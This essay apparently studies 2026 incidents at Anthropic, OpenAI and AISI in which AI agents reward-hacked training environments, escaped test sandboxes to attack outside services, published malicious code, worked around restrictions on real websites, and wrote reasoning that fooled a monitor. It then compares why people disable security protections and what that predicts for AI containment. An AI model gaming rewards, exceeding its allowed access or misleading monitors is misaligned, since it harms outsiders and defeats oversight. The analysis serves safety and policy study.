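Agents learn much of their behaviour through reinforcement learning. A model tries a task in an artificial environment, a program scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the environment has a flaw, the model may get a high score by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking, and training then makes the cheating more likely.

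Checking these environments is an indirect form of protection, because a model that has learned to cheat in them may be more willing to break out of a sandbox. Anthropic had tools that checked all its environments automatically, but a person had to decide what to do about each one that was flagged. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and flaws were appearing faster than staff could fix them. Nobody had turned the checks off, but flaws were clearly building up in part because the company had let production outpace review.

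Flawed environments had already led the lab to discard three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview in February, after it found signs of reward hacking. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that never mentioned one, and it was adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty.

Misconfigurations had also caused some training runs to score the model's private reasoning. Anthropic tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its thinking, which would make a monitor that reads the reasoning less useful.

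In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its main training environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and opportunities to cheat. Each environment that staff fixed had to pass a new review before returning to training.

The new process still relied on people to act on its warnings, and Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed valid flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. Anthropic doesn't explain these mistakes, so it would be premature to blame the kind of fatigue that people develop with approval prompts. It has started tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

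To see how much flawed environments matter, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments known to reward or allow cheating. Researchers then put the model in a simplified simulation of the OpenAI incident, in which it could not complete its task honestly. The model attacked a simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, with an error range of about 26% to 52%. None of the eight ordinary Anthropic models tested in the same simulation attacked the simulated Hugging Face.

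That experiment used a much higher concentration of bad environments than normal training, so it shows what severe neglect could cause, not what Anthropic's actual backlog caused. Anthropic thinks remaining flaws in its environments may have contributed to its incidents, but doesn't believe that cheating during training fully explains them.

OpenAI found a similar problem in one of its training runs. Agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when the tools they were supposed to use weren't working, and some received rewards for doing so.

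Tasks with no honest solution can also lead agents to misbehave during tests. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks in the test that led to the Hugging Face incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board at the time. At AISI, faulty instructions in some runs led agents to believe they couldn't solve the task within its limits. Agents there also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions, so fixing the tasks would probably reduce the misbehavior but not end it.

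### Pauses and new safeguards

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it found the first signs of the incidents. It later paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still awaiting human review. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and moved staff to security and safety work. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI described the cost and the delays to its research as significant.

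AISI also paused its highest-risk hacking tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says most testing resumed around the start of October, after AISI tightened its network controls, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests. Staff used to grant internet access by default, but now have to justify it each time.

Anthropic added several layers of protection around the sandbox, including a classifier that monitors for agents that probe the sandbox's limits or unexpectedly get online. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest hacking tests to stronger sandboxes. It searched the records of recent internal tests and found no case in which a model had broken out of its sandbox tools to reach forbidden systems outside. It did find misconfigurations that models had used, so the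 error at Irregular was not isolated.

Outside testers who receive unreleased models with fewer safeguards now have to commit to a set of rules. Before each evaluation, they should:

- Confirm that the sandbox has no internet access, unless Anthropic has agreed to an exception.
- Ask the model to try to escape, under close supervision, and to stop and report if it succeeds.
- Check that the task has a solution.
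- Tell the model which systems it may attack.

Anthropic's partners should also monitor every run live and end it if the agent goes beyond the task. These checks add staff time to every evaluation and would be easy to shorten when a release date is close, so their value will depend partly on whether Anthropic verifies that the partners do them.

OpenAI now requires its reasoning monitors to run during all training and tests that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the training or test if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If such a rule had applied to the alert on 27 June, the staff on call would have needed a good reason to let the test continue.

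Monitors can be wrong too. Anthropic tested one of its offline monitors, which review transcripts after a run, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it relied on Mythos 5's written reasoning, which described everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. The automated review in Claude Code already leaves out an agent's explanations for this reason. Anthropic says its new live classifier reliably catches the behaviour in these incidents, but Anthropic built the classifier after they happened, so future incidents will be a harder test.

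Anthropic took some of its most expensive measures before any of the July disclosures. In early April, it began a company-wide security effort because its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. It reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new product features. Teams could return to their old work only after meeting strict conditions, which most had done by early summer. Because of this effort, Anthropic's computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default.

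By this account, Anthropic accepted a substantial loss of speed even though no public scandal had forced it to. But it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. Blocking traffic from its own clusters did not close an open connection at Irregular.

In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

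OpenAI delayed its Astra model while it reviewed its safety practices, and by the end of September it had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra at all, according to 凤凰网. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in tests of whether it behaved as intended. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*. The decision probably delayed this model line by a month or two, which is serious in such a competitive industry but much less so than abandoning the line.

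OpenAI was also under outside pressure by then. Sabin reports that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed it over the Hugging Face incident and that other states had asked it to preserve documents, so it is hard to tell how much OpenAI would have done if the incident had stayed private.

Some employees doubt that the new caution will last. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), three former employees say OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. They worry that it may retreat from a recent safety commitment. OpenAI says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information and has not abandoned the commitment. In November, staff at both OpenAI and Anthropic accused managers of putting the technology race ahead of safety, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn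 new AI models may be too powerful*. The accusers are in a dispute with management, but they are also among the few people who can see how decisions get made.

### Letting outsiders check

Most of what is known about these incidents comes from the organisations responsible for them. METR's work on the OpenAI case revealed how many agents had taken part, which shows why independent investigation is useful.

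The terms of a review affect how much it can reveal. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain that their assessment for METR relied entirely on Anthropic's own report, and that Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the assessment. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR didn't change its conclusions. Even so, a reviewer who sees only the company's report has little chance of finding a problem the company missed.

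Anthropic has since offered better access. In September it signed an agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to employees who are allowed to share confidential information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company has also begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR will publish its risk assessments.

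METR (2026) also checked its own evaluations and said in August that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

### Whether test sandboxes should have internet access

Security specialists disagree about whether labs should respond to breaches by sealing their sandboxes completely. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, argues that testers can measure a model's abilities only by getting "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario", according to TNW's *AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches* (2026). A real attacker can look things up, download tools and use online services. A model tested without these might fail at an attack it could carry out in the real world, and the lab might then release it with safeguards that are too weak.

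Irregular has an interest in this argument. Its misconfigured environments let Claude reach the internet, a mistake that would look less serious if internet access became a normal part of testing. Its business also depends on labs considering its tests realistic. But the argument still has some force. AISI, which doesn't sell tests, gave its agents internet access for the same reason, and Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh realism against risk.

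Federico Charosky, founder of the security firm Quorum Cyber, made a weaker argument to TNW, saying that models are already being tested on the internet, whether or not anyone intended it. This accurately describes what went wrong, but it doesn't justify allowing such tests.

Realism also matters for predicting how a model will behave. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about why newer models did better. Better training could explain the improvement, or the newer models may have detected that they were being tested, in which case the results would be weak evidence of how they would behave outside a test.

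When Anthropic recreated the PyPI incident in simulation, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the results can't fully show how they would act in a real one. Researchers could try to build more convincing simulations, but that gets harder as models get better at detecting them.

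A live internet connection might not solve the problem either. Mythos 5 was on the real internet when it published its malicious package, and it still wrote that it was in a simulation. A tester who opened the sandbox to make a test more realistic could get the same ambiguous evidence and also harm people outside the test.

AISI and Anthropic have both moved towards restricted internet access. AISI is building detailed network controls into its simulated networks, which should let agents use the tools they need without being able to contact strangers. Anthropic's rules make a sealed sandbox the default for outside testers. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester decide together whether they can reliably detect and stop an agent that goes beyond the task. Restricted access seems better than open access or a complete ban, because many tests need only a few online resources. Tests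 run this way will still miss some abilities, particularly in attacks that involve deceiving people, which testers can't safely try on the public.

The case for open access also depends on testers noticing quickly when something goes wrong. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't detected the intrusions themselves. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, told TNW that there may be other victims nobody knows about.

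## Why protections were kept or dropped

Linux developers, software vendors, PC gamers and AI labs have all run computers without protections they could have used. The table compares 14 cases. Harm counts as visible if the people deciding whether to keep a protection would normally have noticed it.

| Protection | Cost and its size | Who decided | Who bore the risk | Was harm visible? | What happened |
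|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Spectre and Meltdown fixes in Linux | Speed: under 1% on an average machine, over 30% in some tests | Linux developers, then operators | Operators and their users | No | On by default |
| STIBP for every Linux program | Speed: about 50% on some loads | Linux developers | Computer owners | No | Withdrawn, then limited to some programs |
| Position-independent programs on 32-bit Linux | Speed: about 10% | Linux distributions | Users | No | Limited to exposed programs |
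| Random library addresses on Linux, 2022 | No known overhead, but developers wanted large files to load faster | Linux developers, apparently without realising | Users | No | Weakened, then partly repaired |
| SELinux on servers | Broken software and hours of repair | Vendors and administrators | Companies running the servers | No | Weakened on many vendors' advice |
| SELinux on Android | Engineering work, size unknown | Google | Phone owners | No | Compulsory |
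| Site Isolation in desktop Chrome | Memory: 10–13% | Google | People browsing | No | On for all sites |
| Chrome's sandbox in containers | Browser doesn't start | Developers of scripts | The service and its customers | No | Off in some containers |
| System-call filter in Kubernetes | Programs might break | Kubernetes developers | Companies running clusters | No | Off by default |
| Memory integrity in Windows | Speed: a few frames per second in one game | Microsoft, then PC owners | PC owners | Rarely | On by default, with instructions for turning it off |
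| TPM and Secure Boot on FACEIT | Setting up the computer | FACEIT | Other players | Yes, as cheating | Compulsory |
| Approval prompts in Claude Code | Interruptions: up to hundreds a day | Developers using it | Developers, employers and outsiders | Sometimes, as lost files | Off in a quarter of interactive sessions |
| Monitoring of OpenAI's hacking tests | Possible delay, size unknown | OpenAI's executives and staff | OpenAI and outsiders | Only after weeks | Missing in July 2026, now compulsory |
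| Limits on internet access in AISI's tests | Less realistic results | AISI | AISI and outsiders | Only after three days | Missing, now being added |

These cases aren't a fair sample, but they can still reveal where an explanation fails.

In most of these cases, nobody would have noticed an attack, whether the protection was kept or dropped, so visible harm explains only some of the decisions. FACEIT is the clearest exception, because cheating damaged the matches it ran and it responded by making protections compulsory.

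### A limit of 5% to 10%

Many security researchers believe that operators will accept only a small slowdown. *SoK: Eternal War in Memory* (Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, 2013) reviewed defences against attacks that corrupt a program's memory and concluded that those with an overhead above roughly 10% "do not tend to gain wide adoption". It added that some people put the limit at 5%, and cited the rules of a security competition run by Microsoft.

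The table shows seven of the defences compared. Stack cookies are secret values that a program checks to see whether the memory next to them has been overwritten. A shadow stack keeps a second copy of the addresses that tell a program where to continue after each function. The last two defences check that a program uses only the memory it should.

| Defence | Average overhead | Highest overhead | In use in 2013? | Compatibility problem |
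|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking code from running in data areas | 0% | 0% | Yes | Programs that compile code as they run |
| Address randomisation, libraries only | 0% | 0% | Yes | Needs code that can move |
| Stack cookies | 0% | 5% | Yes | None |
| Shadow stack | 5% | 12% | No | Some error handling |
| Address randomisation, whole 32-bit programs | 10% | 26% | No | Needs code that can move |
| Baggy Bounds Checking | 60% | 127% | No | None |
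| SoftBound with CETS | 116% | 300% | No | Existing libraries |

None of the defences with an average slowdown of 5% or more was in general use. But seven of the ten unused defences in the full comparison also had trouble working with existing program files, so speed may not have been the main obstacle. Szekeres and colleagues think PointGuard, an earlier defence that encrypts memory addresses, failed mainly because it was incompatible with existing software.

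The two kinds of address randomisation are the best evidence that distributions limit how much overhead they will accept. Both kinds need code that can run at any address, but distributions adopted the one with no overhead and held back the one that averaged 10% until 64-bit processors reduced the overhead.

The exact limit is much less certain. The developers of each defence measured its overhead themselves, using different machines and sometimes different programs. The tests also kept the processor constantly busy, which tends to exaggerate overhead.

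STIBP fits the theory well, since Linux developers withdrew it within weeks of users noticing the slowdown. The main Spectre and Meltdown fixes stayed on despite slowing some tests by more than 30%, so they fit it only if the limit applies to the average machine.

The theory is worst at explaining SELinux on servers, which administrators switched off because it stopped their software from working. Low overhead seems to help keep a protection on, but people will still switch off one that breaks something they need. Szekeres and colleagues would probably agree, since they call it unacceptable for a defence to cause faults in normal operation.

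### Refusing advice that takes too much effort

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that people who ignore security advice are often making a sensible choice. The advice asks everyone to make an effort every day, while only the few people who would otherwise have become victims benefit. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, proposes that advice is worth following only if:

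yearly cost of following it < Δp × H

Here Δp is how much the advice reduces a person's yearly chance of becoming a victim, and H is the harm a victim suffers.

Suppose an attack hits 1% of users each year and each victim spends 10 hours clearing up. The average loss is 1% of 10 hours, or six minutes per user per year, which is about one second a day. Advice that takes each user longer than that to follow takes more time than it saves, even if it prevents every attack.

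Herley applied the same test to phishing, in which criminals use fake websites to steal passwords. About 0.37% of users fell victim each year. If each victim lost 10 hours, the average loss across all users was 2.2 minutes a year. Checking web addresses for a minute a day would take each user 365 minutes a year, or 164 times as long. American banks also refunded most stolen money, so users had little to gain financially from checking.

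Herley thinks security experts miss this because they talk about the worst that could happen. If 0.37% of users are victims, the harm to each victim is about 270 times the average harm per user. Users respond to the average because that is what they experience.

This convincingly explains why people stop reading approval prompts. It also predicts that people will accept protections that require less of them, as most Chrome users presumably have with Site Isolation.

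But the test needs a reliable victim rate, and Herley admits that nobody had one for most attacks on passwords. Ten hours of cleanup is also a modest loss. If an attack could destroy a company, a few disasters would account for most of the average harm, and most users would never have seen one, so their own experience would be a poor guide to the risk.

People also drop protections when they gain nothing by it. The newer laptop, for example, ran slower with its processor fixes turned off. Administrators make a similar mistake when they leave SELinux in permissive mode after repairing their website. Neither case fits easily with the theory that people refuse protections for sensible reasons.

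### A limited budget of patience

A person might accept any one security task but refuse it after doing many others that day. In *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees at two companies about why they did or didn't follow security rules. They found that people follow the rules up to a certain point, then comply less. They proposed that each employee has a limited willingness to comply, which companies should manage as carefully as money.

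Seventeen interviews are enough to suggest this idea but not to measure anyone's limit. A larger study, *“Comply or Die” Is Dead* (Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, 2013), supports part of the idea. It analysed interviews with 126 employees and found that people broke security rules mainly because they felt the rules conflicted with their work.

Herley's test weighs the effort of following each piece of advice against its benefit. If patience is limited, the order of requests matters too, because a useless request in the morning can use up the attention required for an important one in the afternoon. Anthropic's paid testers only partly fit this prediction. They got worse at catching dangerous commands during a session, but they approved most of them even at the start, when they should still have had patience left.

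The practical lesson for companies is to remove approval requests that achieve little, even if each takes only a second. Codex's sandbox does this by letting most actions run without approval.

Users' limited patience does little to explain why Linux developers withdrew STIBP, which required no action from them. It also does little to explain decisions by specialists, such as Canonical and Intel's agreement to remove Spectre fixes from graphics software.

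### Losses that fall on someone else

People have less reason to keep a protection if someone else will suffer the damage. Economists call such damage an externality. Ross Anderson applied this idea to computer security in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), starting with fraud at cash machines.

When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless, which eventually led to widespread fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively.

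The comparison is persuasive because the banks offered much the same service under different rules. The countries must have differed in other ways too, so liability may not explain the whole difference.

Anderson also describes an argument by the economist Hal Varian about attacks that use thousands of hijacked home computers to overload a website. A computer owner might pay $100 for software that protects their own machine, but probably wouldn't pay even $1 to stop it from attacking Amazon. Varian suggested making the source networks pay for the damage, so they would press their customers to install protection. *Information Security Economics*, a later survey, describes a comparison between an insecure computer and a coal fire, whose owner doesn't pay for the pollution it causes.

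Software vendors have another reason to neglect security. A system becomes more valuable as more people write programs for it, so its vendor wants to attract developers quickly. Compulsory security makes the developers' work harder. Anderson argues that it is therefore rational for a vendor to release a product early, fix it later and leave users with most of the support work.

This explains why SELinux is weakened on servers better than overhead does, because customers bear most of the risk when vendors advise them to weaken it. It also fits OpenAI's hacking tests, where some of the damage was to Hugging Face.

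FACEIT used a solution similar to Varian's. A player who turns off Secure Boot makes cheating against others easier, and FACEIT makes that player bear the consequences by refusing to let them play.

But a gamer who turns off memory integrity and a developer in bypass mode both endanger their own computers. Externalities don't explain these choices, although they may explain why neither person thinks much about harm to others.

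### Guards removed from factory machines

People also disable protections outside computing. Many factory machines have guards, such as a door that stops the machine when someone opens it. Workers can defeat these guards by removing a switch or using a spare part to make the switch register the door as closed. The worker who defeats the guard is often the one who could lose a hand in an accident.

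Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) studied the bypassing of machine guards for Germany's workplace accident insurers in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*. In 2004 they collected 940 questionnaires from people who worked in or oversaw metalworking companies. About two-thirds of the respondents were inspectors or safety specialists. Separately, inspectors visiting companies recorded 202 cases in a detailed questionnaire, which they filled in whenever they found a bypassed guard or an employee told them about one.

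The 940 respondents estimated that just under 37% of guards were bypassed permanently or some of the time. Safety specialists working for the companies put the share at just under a third. These figures are informed guesses because nobody counted the guards. The 202 machines can't be used to make a better estimate because inspectors included only machines with a bypassed guard.

The reasons for defeating guards resemble those for switching off protections in computing. In the larger survey, 43% of the answers concerned time: 22% were about working faster, 14% about pressure to perform and 7% about higher output. In the 202 detailed cases, about a quarter of responses mentioned faster work or higher productivity, and a similar share mentioned a better view of the work. Defeating the guard took 12 minutes on average and usually required no special equipment.

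On roughly 30–40% of the machines where someone had bypassed the guard for automatic running or setting up, workers had no safe way to do the job with the guard on. Their position was much like that of a developer whose browser won't start inside a container.

Managers and manufacturers often knew about the practice. Nearly 60% of respondents in the detailed cases said their company tolerated it, and 14% said their company expected operators to do it. In 19 cases, the manufacturer's service staff had shown people how to do it.

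The operators also thought the practice was fairly safe. On a scale from 1 (very low danger) to 6 (very high), they rated their machines 2.53 on average, while inspectors and safety specialists rated them 4.23. Accidents had happened on about 27 of these machines, and there had been 13 near misses, though the bypassed guard wasn't necessarily the only cause.

These results count against the view that people will keep a protection if they bear the risk themselves and the harm is easy to see. They also weaken Herley's claim that users understand risks better than experts do. However, the inspectors may have exaggerated the danger, since their job is to find it.

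A follow-up survey suggests that management makes a difference. *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen* (2024), from DGUV, the umbrella body for Germany's accident insurers, reports that 839 people surveyed between 2020 and 2022 estimated that guards were bypassed on 27.2% of machines. This is lower than the earlier figure, but the new survey covered more industries and its figure is for machines instead of individual guards.

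| | Managers had tolerated bypassing | Managers did not tolerate it |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with guards bypassed at least some of the time | 33% | 22.9% |
| Machines with guards bypassed permanently | 10.9% | 5.7% |
| Respondents reporting an accident caused by it | 36.8% | 17.9% |

Managers' tolerance may not explain the whole difference, because small companies were more likely to tolerate bypassing and may also have had older machines or fewer safety staff. But even where managers didn't tolerate it, people bypassed guards on more than a fifth of machines.

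A guard's design also seems to affect how often people bypass it. In DGUV's survey, 45.4% of respondents said people often or constantly bypassed movable guards such as doors. Only 14.9% said this of devices such as light barriers, which stop a machine when someone reaches into a beam but otherwise interfere less with the work.

EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a French summary of the same survey, attributes about 10,000 workplace injuries a year in Germany, some of them fatal, to bypassed guards.

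### Getting used to the risk

The factory study also suggests how people come to accept a risk they would once have refused. Apfeld and colleagues write that a worker who has seen nothing go wrong a thousand times concludes that nothing ever goes wrong. After that, the worker no longer weighs the risk each time. When someone had bypassed a guard for a particular task, the guard stayed bypassed in 69% of cases when the machine returned to automatic running.

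Safety researchers had described this process before. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called it the normalisation of deviance in a study of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers had come to accept damage to the rocket's seals because earlier flights had returned safely. In 1997, Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, argued that pressure to save money and effort pushes organisations towards the limits of safety, often without anyone deciding to take a large risk.

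The factory figures are weaker evidence of this than they may seem, because Apfeld and colleagues recorded each operator's opinion only once and couldn't tell whether it changed. Some operators may have thought the guard unnecessary from the beginning and bypassed it for that reason.

AISI was slow to reconsider open internet access, which fits the idea quite well. The risk grew as models improved, but the rule stayed the same. This is a little different from a worker becoming careless, but in both cases earlier success made the arrangement look safe.

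The loss of random library addresses on Linux in 2022 came from a single patch whose developers don't seem to have seen the risk, so drift can't explain it. *SoK: On the Fragility of Memory Error Exploit Mitigations*, by Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert, offers the better explanation that defences of this kind often fail "when assumptions change". The patch changed an assumption about where the kernel could place libraries.

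### A rule for comparing cases

Much of this fits into one comparison, which extends Herley's test to cover losses that fall on others and penalties for switching a protection off. A person or company that cares only about its own costs should keep a protection if:

e × p × s × L + F ≥ G

- e is the share of the harm that the protection stops.
- p is the chance of that harm in a year without the protection.
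- s is the share of the loss that falls on whoever decides.
- L is the total loss if the harm happens.
- F is the yearly penalty for switching the protection off, such as a lost contract.
- G is the yearly saving from switching it off.

High overhead and each interruption raise G. If people lose patience, they stop paying attention, and e also falls. Externalities make s small, and drift lowers the decider's estimate of p without changing the real danger. FACEIT and Google kept protections on mainly by raising F, since a player or phone manufacturer that refused would lose access to something valuable.

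The rule assumes that somebody makes a decision, so it does not apply to the 2022 Linux patch or the internet connection that Anthropic's contractor left open by mistake. It also treats a 1% chance of losing $100 million the same as a certain loss of $1 million, although the first could bankrupt a small company. And it allows only two choices, keeping the protection or dropping it, when an exception for one program may recover most of G and give up only a little protection. openSUSE tried this for Windows games.

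### A $10 million server fleet

Suppose a company spends $10 million a year on servers, and a protection takes up 8% of their capacity. Switching the protection off would save $800,000 a year if the company could then run fewer servers. If the servers were mostly idle, switching it off would save almost nothing.

All the other inputs are illustrative. The protection stops 80% of the harm from one kind of attack, which has a 2% chance of succeeding each year without it. A successful attack would cost $30 million, half of which would fall on customers. There is no penalty for switching the protection off. Its yearly value to the company is:

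0.8 × 0.02 × 0.5 × $30 million = $240,000

| | 8% overhead | 1% overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the protection to the company | $240,000 | $240,000 |
| Saving from switching it off | $800,000 | $100,000 |
| Better choice for the company | Switch it off | Keep it |

The company breaks even at an overhead of 2.4%. If it also had to pay for its customers' losses, it would break even at 4.8%. Between these two figures, the company would save money by removing the protection, even though the protection is worth keeping once its customers' losses are included. A penalty of at least $560,000 a year would make it keep the protection even at an overhead of 8%.

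These results depend heavily on the chance of an attack, which the company can't observe directly. The protection is worthwhile if that chance is above about 6.7% a year at 8% overhead, or about 0.8% a year at 1% overhead. Even if the true chance is 2% a year, the company has an 82% chance of going ten years without an attack. It might easily decide the danger is negligible and remove a protection it ought to keep.

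### Twenty minutes a day of prompts

Suppose a self-employed developer charges $100 an hour, works 240 days a year and spends 20 minutes a day answering a coding agent's approval prompts. Those prompts take 80 hours a year, worth $8,000. An automated check that took one minute a day would cost $600 a year, made up of $400 of the developer's time and $200 in fees.

In this example, the share of harm stopped comes from Anthropic's experiment with paid testers. The other inputs are again illustrative. Without either protection, the agent has a 5% chance each year of causing a $200,000 loss, and the developer would pay half of it.

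| | Approval prompts | Automated check |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harm stopped | 14% | 89% |
| Value to the developer each year | $700 | $4,450 |
| Cost each year | $8,000 | $600 |
| Better choice for the developer | Switch them off | Keep it |

The prompts wouldn't be worthwhile even for a developer who caught every dangerous command, because that developer would do $8,000 worth of work a year to gain $5,000. They would have to take no more than 12.5 minutes a day to be worthwhile. For someone as inattentive as the testers, the limit would be less than two minutes.

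The case for the automated check depends much less on the experiment being right, because at these costs the check would be worth keeping even if it stopped only 12% of the harm. The prompts could still make sense for a developer doing unusually dangerous work, such as changing a hospital's live database, where harm could be much more likely and the loss much larger.

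## What the record predicts for AI containment

The cases so far suggest a simple argument that people will weaken the containment of AI agents:

1. Containment makes agents slower and less useful.
2. Whoever decides how tightly to contain an agent bears little of the harm it could do.
3. Serious harm is rare at first, so the danger looks small.
4. Labs, companies and developers will therefore loosen containment.

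The premises are mostly true, but the conclusion is too broad. The record is good reason to expect most approval prompts to disappear, because they interrupt people all day. It is a much weaker reason to expect the same of sandboxes, since one that suits the job may go unnoticed.

### Slower and less useful agents

Gwern made an early economic case for the first premise in the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The essay answered a proposal to avoid danger by building only "tool AIs", which give people information and leave them to act on it. Google Maps is a tool in this sense, because it suggests a route and a person drives. Gwern replied that people want to reach their destination rather than get good advice about the route, so they will prefer an AI that acts for them unless it is considerably worse.

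The essay relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. As engineers speed up one part of a job, the parts they haven't improved take up a larger share of the total time. If a person accounts for half the time a trading system needs to make a decision, faster software can at most double the system's speed.

Approval prompts have the same effect. Suppose a coding job requires five minutes of a user's time for prompts, however fast the agent works:

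| Agent's working time | Time spent on prompts | Prompts as a share of the job | Speed without prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 5 minutes | 8% | 1.08 times as fast |
| 6 minutes | 5 minutes | 45% | 1.8 times as fast |
| 1 minute | 5 minutes | 83% | 6 times as fast |

The overhead of the Spectre and Meltdown fixes mostly fell as processors improved, but waiting for a person to approve an agent's actions becomes a relatively larger delay as agents improve. Developers who tolerate approval prompts today may therefore not tolerate them next year.

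Gwern also gives a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, since it can choose to only answer questions, and that it does better whenever acting helps. By the same reasoning, an agent with full access should be at least as useful as one in a sandbox. But the proof assumes that the agent has learned when not to act. The Cursor agent that wiped PocketOS's database hadn't learned this, and the company would have been better off with an agent that couldn't reach the database.

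A sandbox can even make an agent more useful, because people can leave the agent to work alone if it can't do much damage. OpenAI's staff already let their agents do most of their work this way. This is a serious objection to the first premise, but it is weaker for steps that need access outside the sandbox, such as downloading a package. A user whose job fails at one of those steps has a reason to loosen the sandbox, even if it has caused no trouble until then.

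### Who pays for the harm

Some of those harmed in 2026 had no part in the decisions that exposed them. Hugging Face didn't choose the settings for OpenAI's tests, and AISI gave Mythos 5 internet access without asking the software maintainer whom the model later pressured.

OpenAI and Anthropic also bore some of the harm, because both paused some of their training. A developer who uses bypass mode may be risking mainly their own files. So it is an exaggeration to say that the people who decide bear little of the harm.

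But the labs faced most of these consequences only after they had discovered the harm. When OpenAI's staff let a test continue in June, stopping it would certainly have caused a delay, while a scandal was only a possibility. The German factory workers who bypassed machine guards risked their own hands, so bearing the risk doesn't guarantee caution either. The argument would still be fairly strong without its second premise.

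### Harm that is rare at first

In a 2025 essay on Embrace The Red, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applies Diane Vaughan's idea about the Challenger disaster, the normalisation of deviance, to AI. The essay uses the term for a gradual over-reliance on language models' output, especially in agents. Rehberger thinks the models are unreliable and system designers shouldn't trust them. According to a summary on daily.dev, the essay argues that companies mistake an absence of successful attacks for good security, and that competition drives them to release risky systems.

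In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a blog post about the essay, the programmer Willison (2025) asked whether anyone would care about hidden instructions before they caused "real economic harm" that made headlines.

One developer's experience is a poor guide to whether an agent is safe. Suppose an agent does serious damage once in every 2,000 sessions. A developer has about a 69% chance of completing 750 sessions without any damage, and could then reasonably conclude that the agent is safe. A company with 200 developers, each running 750 sessions, should expect about 75 damaging sessions. If the company records these incidents and reviews the records, it can detect a danger that most of its developers never encounter.

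This premise no longer held for the labs by the end of 2026, because they had tightened containment in response to their own public and embarrassing incidents. Individual developers seem to have reacted much less. The share of Claude Code users with allow-rules was still growing in June, two months after the PocketOS deletion. Willison's question also remains open, because the labs' agents caused those incidents by going too far in pursuit of a task, not by following an attacker's hidden instructions.

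### Why the conclusion doesn't follow automatically

Linux's main Spectre and Meltdown fixes fit the first and third premises, yet they are still on by default. Keeping them on takes no effort, and they seldom break anything, which seems to matter more than their overhead.

Gwern admits that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there". Aviation shows how long people can resist that pressure. Airlines still employ human pilots to oversee autopilots, although Gwern doubts that these pilots make flights safer overall.

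*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is more optimistic. It describes AI as a tool that people "can and should remain in control of", and argues that this doesn't require drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Android and Site Isolation give this view some support, since Google made both protections work with ordinary engineering. But both took years, and on Android Google could force manufacturers to cooperate, while nobody has that power over every company that deploys an agent.

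Some loosening would also be sensible. Linux leaves page-table isolation off on processors that don't need it, and a company might give a model more freedom as it proves reliable. But nobody can yet check a model's intentions the way researchers can check a manufacturer's repair of a known chip flaw. A model may behave well in tests only because it has recognised that it is being tested.

### Where AI differs from the earlier cases

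The gain from loosening containment is often much larger for agents than for ordinary software. The company in the $10 million server fleet example could save at most 8% by removing a protection. An agent without network access may be unable to finish a job, in which case its user loses the job's whole value. This is more like Chrome failing to start in a container than like a processor running slower, and developers got Chrome to start by turning off its sandbox.

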